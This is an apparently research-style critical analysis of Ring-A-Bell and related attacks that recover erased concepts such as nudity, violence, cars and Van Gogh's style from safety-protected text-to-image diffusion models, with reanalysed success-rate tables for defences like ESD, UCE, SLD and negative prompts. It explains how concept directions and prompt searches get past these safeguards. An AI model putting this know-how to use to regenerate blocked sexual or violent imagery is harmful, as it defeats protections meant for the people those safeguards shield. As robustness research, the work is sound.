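The prompt lands at exactly z only if the encoder is shared, and even then it can fail, because G′ may no longer turn z into a car. A different encoder might happen to put the prompt somewhere else that also produces a car, but the argument gives no reason to expect that.

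There is good evidence that h′ often stays high somewhere. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) attacked seven erasure and guidance methods using the protected models' weights and a few example pictures. They used Textual Inversion, which learns a vector for a made-up word so that the model reproduces the pictures. Across ten erased objects, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object rose from about 10% to 58%.

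The vector learned by Textual Inversion seems to depend on what a model can already draw, rather than teaching it the object from scratch. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's training data. Textual Inversion worked much worse for the missing digit.

They also found that vectors learned on erased models produced the erased concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and concluded that erasure had merely moved the concept to new inputs. But Ring-A-Bell needs transfer from the original model to the erased one, which is harder. The original model has many embeddings that produce a car, and an attacker who can't see the erased model may choose one that no longer works.

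An experiment that kept the encoder fixed and changed the denoiser also shows how much h′ matters. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports moving a hardened text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three related generators. White-box attacks succeeded 13% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, for which the encoder was trained, and 44% of the time on DreamShaper, one of the three.

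### Blocks inside the denoiser

Most erasure methods fine-tune the denoiser on one or a few phrases. Training lowers h′ at the embeddings of those phrases, but it's an open question how far the effect spreads. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this for ESD in *AEGIS*. They erased "nudity" and compared the denoiser's noise predictions before and after, for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and its closest synonym, but not much for the three looser associates.

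A change in predicted noise isn't the same as a change in the picture, but the erased model produced the concept for 20% of a set of ordinary prompts, and for 76% after a white-box search. Li and colleagues suggest that a single word sits to one side of the cluster of expressions for a concept, while adversarial prompts sit near the middle. If they are right, ĉ is a good way to find where the erasure is weak, because an average over 50 varied prompt pairs should point towards the middle of the cluster rather than at any one word.

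Ring-A-Bell should therefore transfer well to models tuned on a few phrases. It should do worse when the developer trains on a wide range of phrasings, and worse still when the training includes adversarial prompts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) similarly describes methods that intervene in attention as too dependent on the prompts used for erasure.

Linear edits such as UCE, by Gandikota and colleagues, allow a more exact prediction. For one erased embedding c with replacement c*, UCE's least-squares solution for the key and value matrices acts on any embedding e as follows:

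W e = W_old e + a(e) · W_old (c* − c), with a(e) = cᵀN⁻¹e

N is the sum of ccᵀ and the corresponding products for the preserved embeddings, and the formula assumes that N has an inverse. The edit only adds a fixed vector, scaled by a(e), to the output, so it has no effect where a(e) is zero.

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study this formula because it can damage harmless concepts. They prove that if a preserved embedding overlaps with the erased one to degree λ, as defined by N, its output shifts by at least λ times as much as the erased embedding's output. To prevent this, they allow only edits that leave the output for every preserved embedding exactly unchanged.

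That remedy can weaken security, because a linear edit that leaves the embeddings of "truck" and "bus" unchanged must also leave every linear combination of them unchanged. Cars, trucks and buses have much in common, so part of the car direction may well be such a combination, and the edit can't remove that part. Preserving more concepts may therefore let more of ĉ through.

### The linear case in numbers

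Take the simplest possible edit, which just deletes the direction of the concept's name. Let n be a vector of length 1 that represents the word "car". The edit turns each embedding e into

e − (n · e)n

An embedding whose only car content lies along n loses all of it.

Now let ĉ also have length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 between it and n. They are similar but not identical, since ĉ comes from whole sentences about cars. By Pythagoras,

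ĉ = 0.8n + 0.6m

where m has length 1 and is at right angles to n. The edit deletes 0.8n and leaves 0.6m. With a strength coefficient of η = 3, the attacker adds 2.4n + 1.8m to the starting prompt's embedding, and 1.8m survives. That is longer than the whole of ĉ was before the edit.

The result is quite sensitive to the cosine:

| Cosine between ĉ and the deleted vector | Surviving length at η = 1 | Surviving length at η = 3 |
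|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

No value of η helps if the developer deletes ĉ itself, but in theory a large enough η makes up for the loss if the deleted direction is only close to ĉ.

The example leaves out several things, most of which make the attack harder. The biggest is the possibility that m no longer represents a car. If ĉ has picked up roads from its prompt pairs, m could be mostly road, and a prompt that carries 1.8m would produce a picture of an empty road.

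UCE also replaces the concept instead of just deleting it. If the developer had mapped "car" to "tree", the edit would replace 2.4 units of the car's name with 2.4 units of tree, which would compete with the surviving 1.8m in the picture.

The factor of 3 is also too large, because CLIP's last layer rescales each row of the embedding to a roughly fixed length. A real prompt's embedding can therefore point more towards ĉ than an ordinary sentence's does, but it can't simply be three times as long in that direction.

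Because the denoiser isn't linear, the length of the surviving component isn't the probability of seeing a car. The softmax in cross-attention and the layers after it could respond strongly to a surviving component of 0.9 and not at all to one of 0.6, or respond to neither.

An embedding also has 77 rows, and the concept can show up differently in each. When a concept's name has several tokens, UCE edits only the last token's embedding. But later rows carry information about the concept too, such as the row for "lake" in "a red car beside a lake". The edited matrix applies to those rows, but it removes only the part of that information that lies along the edited direction, so this omission, unlike the others, helps the attacker.

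A developer might respond by deleting m too, along with anything else that looks like a car, but other concepts depend on some of those directions. *RASteer* (2026) erases a concept by adjusting the model's internal activity during sampling. It removes the part of its erasure direction that overlaps with a list of concepts to keep, so when the overlap is large, little of the direction is left to erase the concept.

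### Blocks before and after the denoiser's weights

**Guidance.** A negative prompt works on the noise predictions, so odd wording is no protection against it. If the denoiser is drawing a car, its prediction will tend to resemble the one for "car", whatever the prompt said. The attacker has to overpower the guidance. Suppose that, measured along the concept, the prediction without a prompt contributes 0, the negative prompt contributes 1, and the attack prompt contributes a. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined prediction is

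1 + 7.5 × (a − 1)

An ordinary prompt has a = 1, so the concept's strength is 1, compared with 7.5 without the negative prompt. At a ≈ 1.87, the strength is back to 7.5. These figures assume that contributions add up, which is only roughly true, but they suggest that η should matter a great deal here and that stronger guidance should help the defender.

The experiments by Pham and colleagues fit this account. Ordinary Textual Inversion worked against models with edited weights but failed against negative prompts. It succeeded only after they rewrote its objective to compensate for the negative prompt, and SLD also needed a special version. These changes raised recognition of the erased objects from 29% to 76% for negative prompts and from 23% to 80% for SLD's medium setting. SLD's maximum setting was the hardest to beat, but it could change the whole meaning of a picture.

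A model-agnostic attacker can't tune a prompt to the target's guidance, and can only choose a larger η without knowing whether it will be enough. Fixed prompts should therefore work well against weak guidance and less well against strong guidance. However, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a broad "unsafe" direction mixes too many things together, so weak guidance leaves the concept in and strong guidance also suppresses harmless features.

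**Projection of the embedding.** Some defences, such as SAFREE, alter only the embedding, so the model becomes G ∘ Π ∘ τ, where Π is the alteration. G can still draw cars, so the attack's success depends on whether Π(z) still encodes a car. When Π deletes a set of directions, the linear example applies with n replaced by the whole set, and the attack should fail if the set covers the useful part of ĉ.

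*Semantic Surgery* (2025) comes close to running Ring-A-Bell backwards. It estimates how strongly a concept is present in the prompt, ρ̂, and subtracts that amount of a concept direction Δ from the embedding. If the true strength is ρ, the altered embedding differs from the ideal one, which has no trace of the concept, by at most

ξ + |ρ − ρ̂| · ‖Δ‖

where ξ allows for embeddings that aren't exactly a harmless scene plus a multiple of Δ. If the estimate matches the attacker's η, the defence should cancel the attack almost completely. If the estimate can't go above 1 and the prompt carries the concept at strength 3, up to two units remain. Gibberish is a further problem, because ξ presupposes a version of the prompt without the concept, and it's unclear what that would be for a string with no recognisable concept word in it.

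**With a changed text encoder**, the placement argument no longer holds. The attacker searched with τ and doesn't know where the new embedding, τ′(p̂), lies. Light fine-tuning might move the prompt's embedding only slightly or a long way. With an unrelated encoder, any success would have to come from fragments of the prompt that both encoders represent similarly. FLUX is an intermediate case. It combines a CLIP encoder with a T5 encoder, so a prompt found with the CLIP encoder has a known embedding in only one of the two.

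Fixed prompts should therefore fail more often against changed encoders than against changed denoisers. Success rates measured later support this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where TEA, the encoder-only method of Farashah and colleagues, stopped all of Ring-A-Bell's fixed prompts.

A prompt filter acts on the text before the encoder does, so we can't predict from its embedding whether a prompt will pass. If two prompts have the same embedding but only one contains a banned word, the filter could block that one and pass the other. The prompt search also doesn't account for the filter, so it may return a string that passes a word list but fails a gibberish test, or the reverse.

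An image checker examines the finished picture. If it catches a fraction q of the pictures that contain the concept, the attack succeeds with probability h′(z) · (1 − q). With h′(z) = 0.9 and q = 0.9, that probability is only 0.09. The attacker wants the erased model to draw the concept clearly, but a clearer concept should also be easier for the checker to recognise.

### A bound, and the prompts it doesn't cover

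The case for changing the encoder also has a theorem behind it. Farashah and colleagues consider two distributions of prompts, one of prompts that produce the concept in the original model and one of prompts that don't. They call the probability that a prompt from a given distribution produces the concept the "concept risk" R. They then prove that, for any modified encoder attached to the original G,

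R(concept prompts) ≤ R(concept-free prompts) + ½ d_H

The last term, the H-divergence, measures how easily yes-or-no classifiers from some family H can tell the two distributions of embeddings apart. Each classifier's share of "yes" answers can differ between the two distributions. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference across H, so it runs from 0 to 2.

The proof is short. The function h maps each embedding z to a number between 0 and 1, so its average equals the area under the curve that plots the probability that h(z) exceeds t, for t from 0 to 1. There are two such curves, one for each distribution, and the areas under them are the two risks. For each t, the test "is h(z) greater than t?" is a yes-or-no classifier. If H contains all these tests, the curves differ by at most ½ d_H at every t, so the two risks also differ by at most ½ d_H.

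For example, if concept-free prompts produce a car 2% of the time and the H-divergence is 0.1, prompts about cars can produce one at most 7% of the time.

Models such as ESD and UCE keep the original text encoder, and a simple classifier can separate its embeddings of concept prompts from its embeddings of harmless ones. If H includes such a classifier, the H-divergence is large and the theorem's bound is almost uninformative.

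For modified encoders, the divergence is hard to measure because the tests that H must contain depend on h, and therefore on the entire denoiser. Farashah and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on embeddings averaged over the words of each prompt. After TEA's fine-tuning, this classifier was worse at separating the two sets at every transformer layer of the encoder, as the theory requires. But the denoiser isn't linear and receives each row separately, so it may respond to differences that the classifier misses. The measurement supports the mechanism but doesn't give a value for the divergence in the bound.

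The bound also doesn't cover Ring-A-Bell's prompts. It concerns the average risk over a fixed distribution of prompts, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts from that distribution. An encoder could have a near-zero average risk and still map one string in a billion to a perfect car, and an attacker's search is designed to find such strings.

One can try to repair this by applying the same proof to the distribution of searched prompts, call it Q, since nothing in the proof depends on where the prompts come from. This gives

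R(Q) ≤ R(concept-free prompts) + ½ d_H(concept-free prompts, Q)

But TEA's training doesn't reduce this new divergence. If H includes a classifier that recognises gibberish, the divergence is close to 2, and the bound guarantees only that the risk is at most about 100%. If H contains just the required tests on h, the divergence is small only when searched prompts rarely produce the concept, which is what we wanted to prove.

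Farashah and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their training has an equilibrium at which embeddings of concept prompts and embeddings of harmless prompts have the same distribution, and therefore the same mean. The concept direction is the difference between those means, so an attacker who recomputes it with the modified encoder at that equilibrium gets zero, and multiplying it by a larger η doesn't help.

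Old prompts, however, are fixed strings outside both distributions, so the equilibrium doesn't determine where the new encoder maps them. TEA's success against them must come from how fine-tuning on 250 prompt pairs happened to generalise, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Avoidance and destruction

Whether h′ stays high depends on what an erasure method does to the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two kinds of erasure. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept when a user prompts for it, but leaves the model able to draw it. Despite the name, this category includes methods that edit weights. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to produce pictures of the concept under any conditions.

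Avoidance lowers h′ around the concept's name but leaves it high elsewhere. Ring-A-Bell should transfer to such a model if its prompt lies outside the lowered region. Destruction lowers h′ everywhere, so the attack should fail at every η, regardless of where the prompt lies.

Lu and colleagues tested UCE, the two versions of ESD and four other methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. Task Vector trains a model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them. RECE repeats a UCE-like edit on embeddings that bring the concept back. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

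| Method | Prompt names the concept | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

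All seven methods look about equally good when tested with prompts that name the concept. Textual Inversion can still often recover the concept from models erased with UCE, ESD-x and RECE, but almost never from those erased with gradient ascent. The last column suggests why most developers end up with avoidance. The three methods that best resisted Textual Inversion also did the most harm to the model's other outputs, so a developer who wants a useful model has a reason to choose a method that leaves it open to transferred attacks.

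Textual Inversion can use any vector as its made-up word, but UnlearnDiffAtk has to find real tokens. Against RECE, Textual Inversion succeeded 58% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk only 7%. Ring-A-Bell also has to end with real tokens, so UnlearnDiffAtk is probably the better guide to what it can achieve. Even UnlearnDiffAtk's rate is an optimistic estimate, since that attack has access to the erased model, which Ring-A-Bell does not.

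Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction isn't clean. In another test, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. The model erased with gradient ascent still produced the concept only 3% of the time. The model erased with STEREO produced it 21% of the time, although it had resisted both searches. It evidently kept some ability to finish a picture of the concept, even if text seldom made it produce one.

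In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for that ability by adding a direction inside the denoiser. They compared the original model's internal activity on paired prompts, such as one about a cat and the same prompt with a dog instead. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses this activity as a small number of active features, they picked 30 features that had responded to the cat and weakened after erasure. They then added the average difference on those features to the erased model at every step, without changing the prompt.

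This met their criterion for recovery in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. It worked in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters or logos. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are based on the better of two settings for each combination and test results influenced some of the choices. In a new trial on cats erased with UCE, the direction brought back the cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for a random direction.

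This gives Ring-A-Bell some indirect support. It suggests that much of what the model uses to draw a cat still works after a cross-attention edit. But Shi and colleagues added their signal inside the denoiser, where it can bypass the edited keys and values, while a prompt's embedding has to go through them. Their direction also came from the original model, so it may have supplied some of what the erased model had lost.

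They also tried a plain average difference, without selecting features, which is the closest thing in their study to ĉ. At one of the two settings, it brought back objects in 20% of images, compared with 68% for the selected features, but it brought back styles in 37%, compared with 24%. Nobody has shown that embeddings behave like the denoiser's internal activity, but if they do, a simple average such as Ring-A-Bell's may carry styles better than objects.

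## The original experiment on seven erased or guided models

In 2023, Hsu and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell's prompts on unprotected Stable Diffusion and on seven protected versions of it. Three of the seven used SLD, at its medium, strong and maximum settings, and the other four used ESD, a negative prompt, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not. None of these five methods changes the text encoder, so the prompts should have transferred about as easily as they ever do. Farashah and colleagues, among others, have since re-tested the attack on newer methods, including some that change the encoder.

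### Prompts, images and detectors

The starting prompts came from I2P, which estimates how often Stable Diffusion turns each prompt into an inappropriate image. For nudity, Hsu and colleagues kept 95 prompts with an estimated nudity rate above 50%. For violence, they kept 250 with an inappropriateness rate above 50% and a nudity rate below 50%. The unprotected model was already known to produce unwanted content from these prompts, some of which never mention such content.

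Ring-A-Bell then searched for a replacement for each starting prompt, using the directions from its 50 nudity pairs and 30 violence pairs. The new nudity prompts had 16 tokens and a strength coefficient η of 3, and the violence prompts had 77 tokens and an η of 5.5. Each model made one image per prompt from a fixed random seed. Each nudity prompt accounts for about one percentage point, so a five-point gap is about five images.

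The baseline was the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues, set here to remove clothing from the picture or, for violence, peacefulness.

These are the attack success rates for nudity without a safety checker, in per cent. Under "Union", a starting prompt counts as a success if any of three Ring-A-Bell settings worked.

| Model | Original prompts | Query-free baseline | Ring-A-Bell | Union |
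|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 52.63 | 51.58 | 93.68 | 97.89 |
| ESD | 12.63 | 6.32 | 35.79 | 55.79 |
| SLD-Max | 2.11 | 9.47 | 42.11 | 57.89 |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63 | 13.68 | 61.05 | 86.32 |
| SLD-Medium | 30.53 | 28.42 | 91.58 | 100 |
| Negative prompt | 4.21 | 5.26 | 34.74 | 49.47 |
| Concept Ablation | 58.95 | 56.84 | 89.47 | 96.84 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89 | 37.89 | 68.42 | 94.74 |

And for violence:

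| Model | Original prompts | Query-free baseline | Ring-A-Bell | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 60.4 | 62 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 42.4 | 56 | 54 | 86 |
| SLD-Max | 16 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 40.4 |
| SLD-Strong | 20.8 | 24.2 | 50 | 80.4 |
| SLD-Medium | 34 | 32.8 | 76.4 | 97.2 |
| Negative prompt | 28 | 24.8 | 80 | 94.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 62 | 58.4 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 50.4 | 53.6 | 79.6 | 98.8 |

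(The 24.2 must be a slip, since 250 prompts can only give multiples of 0.4.)

Ring-A-Bell beat the original prompts on every model. Hsu and colleagues report an increase of more than 30% for most concept-removal methods. Measured in percentage points, the increase exceeds 30 for six of the seven protected versions on nudity, but for only three on violence.

### How much of the gain comes from getting past the defence

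The unprotected model also produced nudity far more often from Ring-A-Bell's prompts (93.68%) than from the original prompts (52.63%). Since this model had no defence, the new prompts must carry more of the concept than the originals. That would also raise the rate on an imperfect defence, even if the attack had no special way around it.

A rough correction is to divide each protected model's rate by the unprotected model's rate on the same prompts. This ratio doesn't change if a defence stops the same share of pictures as before.

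| Model | Nudity, original | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| SLD-Max | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| SLD-Strong | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| SLD-Medium | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Negative prompt | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

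Forget-Me-Not's ratio hardly changes for either concept, so richer prompts can account for its entire gain of about 30 points. With Concept Ablation, the attack had no defense to bypass, because the model produced nudity for 56 of the original prompts, compared with only 50 for the unprotected model. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes nudity or violence effectively and say they included both methods for completeness.

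The strongest evidence of a real bypass comes from the guidance methods. SLD-Max stopped nearly all the nudity that the unprotected model generated from the original prompts, but little more than half of what that model generated from Ring-A-Bell's prompts. The negative prompt weakened almost as much on nudity and considerably on violence. ESD's ratio for nudity rises from 0.24 to 0.38, which probably reflects some real transfer, though with so few images chance could account for a good part of the rise. On violence, ESD stopped a larger share of the images under attack than it did with the original prompts.

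This correction is crude. It assumes that a defence stops the same share of pictures however strongly the prompts carry the concept, but a prompt that only weakly evokes a car is surely easier to block than one that strongly evokes it. The unprotected rate also can't exceed 100%, so beyond a certain point it stops rising even if the prompts carry the concept more strongly. A better control would be a set of ordinary prompts that openly ask for the concept and produce it about 94% of the time on the unprotected model. This control matters because Ring-A-Bell's prompts often contain plain words for the concept. Hsu and colleagues had to alter such words before three hosted services would accept the nudity prompts.

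### Weak and strong guidance

As expected, Ring-A-Bell's fixed prompts succeed less often against stronger SLD guidance. From the medium to the strong to the maximum setting, the success rate falls from 91.58% to 61.05% to 42.11% on nudity, and from 76.4% to 50% to 19.2% on violence.

It's harder to say which part of the setting accounts for its effect. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the medium setting intervenes after 10 steps, the strong setting after 7 and the maximum setting from the start. The guidance scale also rises from 1,000 to 2,000 to 5,000, and the threshold changes so that more counts as unsafe. A picture's composition takes shape in the early steps, so the earlier start may matter as much as the added strength.

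SLD-Max and an ordinary negative prompt often behave alike, but on violence, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 19.2% of the time against SLD-Max and 80% against the negative prompt. On nudity, SLD-Max was a slightly weaker defense than the negative prompt. The wording of the unwanted concept may partly explain these differences. The negative prompt for nudity was a short list of near-synonyms, while SLD's default text covers 20 kinds of unwanted content, many related to violence but only a couple to nudity.

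The attack had almost no effect on SLD-Max for violence. It raised the number of flagged images from 40 to 48 out of 250 (16% to 19.2%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Many of those images may be harmless, because Q16 is prone to false positives. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, SLD-Max scored 14% on violence, and they attributed most of its flagged images to detector error. They combined Q16 with NudeNet and used a wider set of prompts, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but it suggests that neither 16% nor 19.2% is far above the detector's false-positive rate.

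ESD also did poorly on violence before the attack, with 42.4% on the original prompts. Hsu and colleagues appear to have tuned its cross-attention layers for violence and the remaining layers for nudity. The cross-attention version suits concepts that a prompt names, but many I2P prompts lead to violent pictures without naming violence.

### Three tries against one

The union scores are much higher, but they count three attempts for each starting prompt, while the original prompts had only one. The score rises from 35.79% to 55.79% for ESD on nudity, and from 19.2% to 40.4% for SLD-Max on violence.

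Suppose each original violence prompt had also had three attempts against SLD-Max, each with an independent 16% chance. At least one would have succeeded with probability

1 − 0.84³ ≈ 0.41

which is almost exactly the union score. Real images from one prompt aren't independent, because some prompts are much likelier to succeed than others, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a large part of the apparent doubling could come from trying again.

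The union reasonably measures what a patient attacker can achieve, since they can prepare three prompts. The single-setting column is fairer for comparing prompts.

### Comparisons with other attacks

The query-free baseline made little difference on most models. Against ESD, it did worse than the original prompts on nudity, but on violence it raised the rate from 42.4% to 56%, two points above Ring-A-Bell. This was the only one of the 16 comparisons in which Ring-A-Bell did worse.

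Beating this baseline is only weak evidence that the concept direction helps, because the two attacks differ in many other ways. For example, the baseline only appends five characters to a prompt, while Ring-A-Bell replaces the whole prompt.

Hsu and colleagues also ran SneakyPrompt, an attack that replaces sensitive words by trial and error until a safety filter lets the picture through. Its nudity rate was 12.63% on ESD and 3.16% on SLD-Max, about the same as with no attack. They explain that an erased model usually produces a harmless picture, which the filter accepts, so SneakyPrompt stops before it finds a prompt that produces nudity. Because SneakyPrompt was designed to get past filters, its low scores on these models are weak evidence of Ring-A-Bell's strength.

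The white-box attack P4D should be a more informative comparison. In one set of figures, P4D succeeds 21.05% of the time on ESD and 2.11% against the negative prompt, compared with 35.79% and 34.74% for Ring-A-Bell. P4D has access to the erased model and Ring-A-Bell doesn't, so it would be odd for P4D to do so much worse unless its settings or objective suited the task badly. In the other set, P4D leads on ESD, 66.31% to 55.79%, and on SLD-Max, while Ring-A-Bell leads on the other three models.

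The two sets are supposed to differ in how the detector decides what counts as nudity. Their labels seem to be swapped, because Hsu and colleagues describe P4D's rule as more lenient, yet the lower figures appear beside it. Ring-A-Bell's five higher figures are also identical to its union scores in the main results, which used the stricter rule. They may therefore reflect three attempts rather than a more lenient detector, and it's unclear which attack did better under the same conditions.

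### Prompt length and strength

Of the four prompt lengths tested for nudity, 16 tokens worked best against ESD and SLD-Max. The success rate against ESD was 14.74% with 8 tokens, 35.79% with 16, 29.47% with 38 and 20% with 77. The rate probably fell beyond 16 tokens partly because longer prompts have far more possible strings to search, and the genetic algorithm presumably ran for no more generations.

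But for violence, the pattern is nearly reversed. Attacks with 77 tokens succeeded 54% of the time against ESD and 80% against the negative prompt, compared with 38.8% and 52.4% for 16 tokens. A violent scene may need more elements than a nude figure, though nobody tested that. Hsu and colleagues report η = 3 for the whole comparison, but their violence results at 77 tokens exactly match their η = 5.5 results, so they probably used 5.5 for violence.

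Ring-A-Bell's success against ESD depends on prompt length. At 77 tokens, it produced nudity from 19 of the 95 prompts, compared with 34 at 16 tokens and 12 for the original prompts. The main results use the length that did best, which a real model-agnostic attacker would have to guess, so the rates for a first attempt on an unfamiliar model could easily be lower.

The nudity results show no clear trend with the strength coefficient η. As η rises from 2 to 3.5, ESD's rate goes from 31.58% to 24.21% to 29.47% to 28.42%, and the highest and lowest rates differ by only seven prompts. Hsu and colleagues prefer η = 3, but no value in this range is clearly best against all the models.

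The results for violence are clearer, and they fit the idea that the attacker has to overcome guidance. Raising η from 4 to 5.5 increased the attack's success rate from 66% to 80% against the negative prompt and from 36.4% to 50% against SLD-Strong. Success against ESD rose by less than four points and was highest at η = 5. Success against SLD-Max rose only from 16% to 19.2%, so a larger η doesn't overcome every kind of guidance.

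The smallest strength tested was η = 2, so the comparison shows how success varies among strong concept vectors, but not how much of it depends on adding a vector at all. A run at η = 0 would show the effect of rewriting a prompt as gibberish by itself.

### Do more pairs give a cleaner direction?

Hsu and colleagues conclude that more prompt pairs yield a direction free of context and so a stronger attack. They varied the number of pairs, N, while holding the prompt length and strength fixed. These are the success rates for some of the models:

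| Concept | N | Unprotected | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 10 | 90.53 | 25.26 | 24.21 | 50.53 | 32.63 |
| Nudity | 30 | 87.37 | 24.21 | 37.89 | 53.68 | 28.42 |
| Nudity | 50 | 93.68 | 35.79 | 42.11 | 61.05 | 34.74 |
| Violence | 10 | 97.60 | 57.20 | 14.40 | 42.80 | 80.80 |
| Violence | 20 | 99.60 | 66.00 | 18.80 | 52.40 | 89.20 |
| Violence | 30 | 96.40 | 54.00 | 19.20 | 50.00 | 80.00 |

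On nudity, 50 pairs did best against all eight models, as expected. But if averaging worked mainly by cancelling random differences between pairs, going from 10 pairs to 30 should have helped more than going from 30 to 50, because the typical error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, N. Instead, 30 pairs did worse than 10 about as often as they did better. The paper also seems to have used only one set of pairs and one run of the search for each N, so luck could have shifted any row by several points.

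The violence results are more direct evidence against the idea that the direction is context-free. The sets of 10 and 20 pairs were about blood, and the larger set did better on all eight models. The set of 30 added firearms and robbery, and performance fell on every model except SLD-Max, where it barely changed. Against ESD, the rate dropped from 66% to 54%. If the direction had already been free of context, averaging over more kinds of violence shouldn't have weakened it much.

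Hsu and colleagues attribute this to Q16's greater sensitivity to blood, and they may well be right. The broader direction could be producing just as much violence of a kind that Q16 misses. If so, the high rates for 10 and 20 pairs come from a direction for blood rather than for violence as a whole. Looking at the images or using a second detector could have settled the matter.

So averaging over more pairs of the same kind does seem to help, but the mix of pairs still decides what the direction contains.

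### Same target, different prompts

The comparison of search methods, meant as a check on the genetic algorithm, may be the most revealing of these tests. It compares the algorithm with PeZ, a gradient-based method that keeps a continuous vector for each token position and repeatedly rounds it to the nearest real token. Hsu and colleagues gave both methods the same settings, so both had the same goal embedding for each starting prompt.

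| Concept | Search | Unprotected | ESD | SLD-Max | Negative prompt | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Genetic algorithm | 93.68 | 35.79 | 42.11 | 34.74 | 68.42 |
| Nudity | PeZ | 93.68 | 11.58 | 37.89 | 56.84 | 74.74 |
| Violence | Genetic algorithm | 96.40 | 54.00 | 19.20 | 80.00 | 79.60 |
| Violence | PeZ | 65.20 | 32.00 | 8.80 | 32.40 | 72.40 |

On the unprotected model, the nudity prompts from the genetic algorithm and those from PeZ each scored 89 hits out of 95. On ESD, the genetic algorithm's prompts scored 34 hits and PeZ's only 11, one fewer than the original prompts. PeZ's prompts did better against the negative prompt, with 54 hits to the genetic algorithm's 33.

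The goal embedding therefore can't explain success by itself. Two prompts can be optimized toward the same embedding, work equally well on an undefended model, and still have very different success rates against a particular defence. They differ in how they miss the goal, since neither search method reaches it exactly. Perhaps PeZ tends to find strings close to the concept's ordinary name. ESD would block those, but they might carry the concept strongly enough to override a negative prompt. The success rates fit that guess, but testing it properly would require comparing the embeddings of the two sets of prompts.

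On violence, the genetic algorithm did better than PeZ on every model, including the unprotected one, so PeZ may simply have ended up further from the optimization target. PeZ's prompts even did worse than the original prompts against ESD and SLD-Max.

### Cars and Van Gogh

Nudity and violence are broad concepts, and the detectors for them are imperfect. Cars are a simpler test, and Hsu and colleagues tried them on ESD. They also tried Van Gogh's style on ESD, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not. In their images, unprotected Stable Diffusion draws the concept, the protected models fail to draw it from the same prompts, and the protected models draw it again from Ring-A-Bell's prompts. Their project page also presents both concepts as demonstrations.

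The paper gives no success rates for either concept and doesn't say how many prompts or images were tried before these were chosen. The pictures show that the attack can bring back an object or a style, but not how often, since the same row of images could come from an attack that succeeds once in three attempts or once in a hundred.

The success rates for Van Gogh's style are missing, though they would have tested the concept vector and two of the defences, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, much more fairly than the nudity results do. Those two defences had hardly removed nudity or violence, so the attack had little to overcome there. They did remove Van Gogh's style in the sample images, and the prompt pairs for it were the cleanest in the study.

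## Is it the direction that does the work? Random tokens, other encoders and nearest words

Hsu and colleagues never ran Ring-A-Bell with a random direction or with no direction, so their results can't separate the effect of the concept direction from the effect of giving strange text to a generator whose developers had mostly tested it on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues came closer to a control by also trying random tokens when they tested JPA, their variant that puts a few new tokens in front of the prompt.

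They used 142 nudity prompts from I2P, with seven tokens for JPA and for each of the baselines below. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Model | No attack | Random tokens | P4D (white-box) | UnlearnDiffAtk (white-box) | JPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 10.56 | 38.03 | 45.86 | 51.00 | 67.16 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 66.90 | 96.47 | 97.74 | 96.48 | 97.01 |
| SLD-Max | 3.79 | 48.59 | 50.61 | 56.34 | 62.04 |
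| SLD-Strong | 13.38 | 54.23 | 60.90 | 61.97 | 71.83 |
| SLD-Medium | 26.76 | 75.35 | 75.71 | 76.76 | 90.85 |
| Negative prompt | 12.09 | 33.33 | 36.43 | 38.02 | 64.79 |

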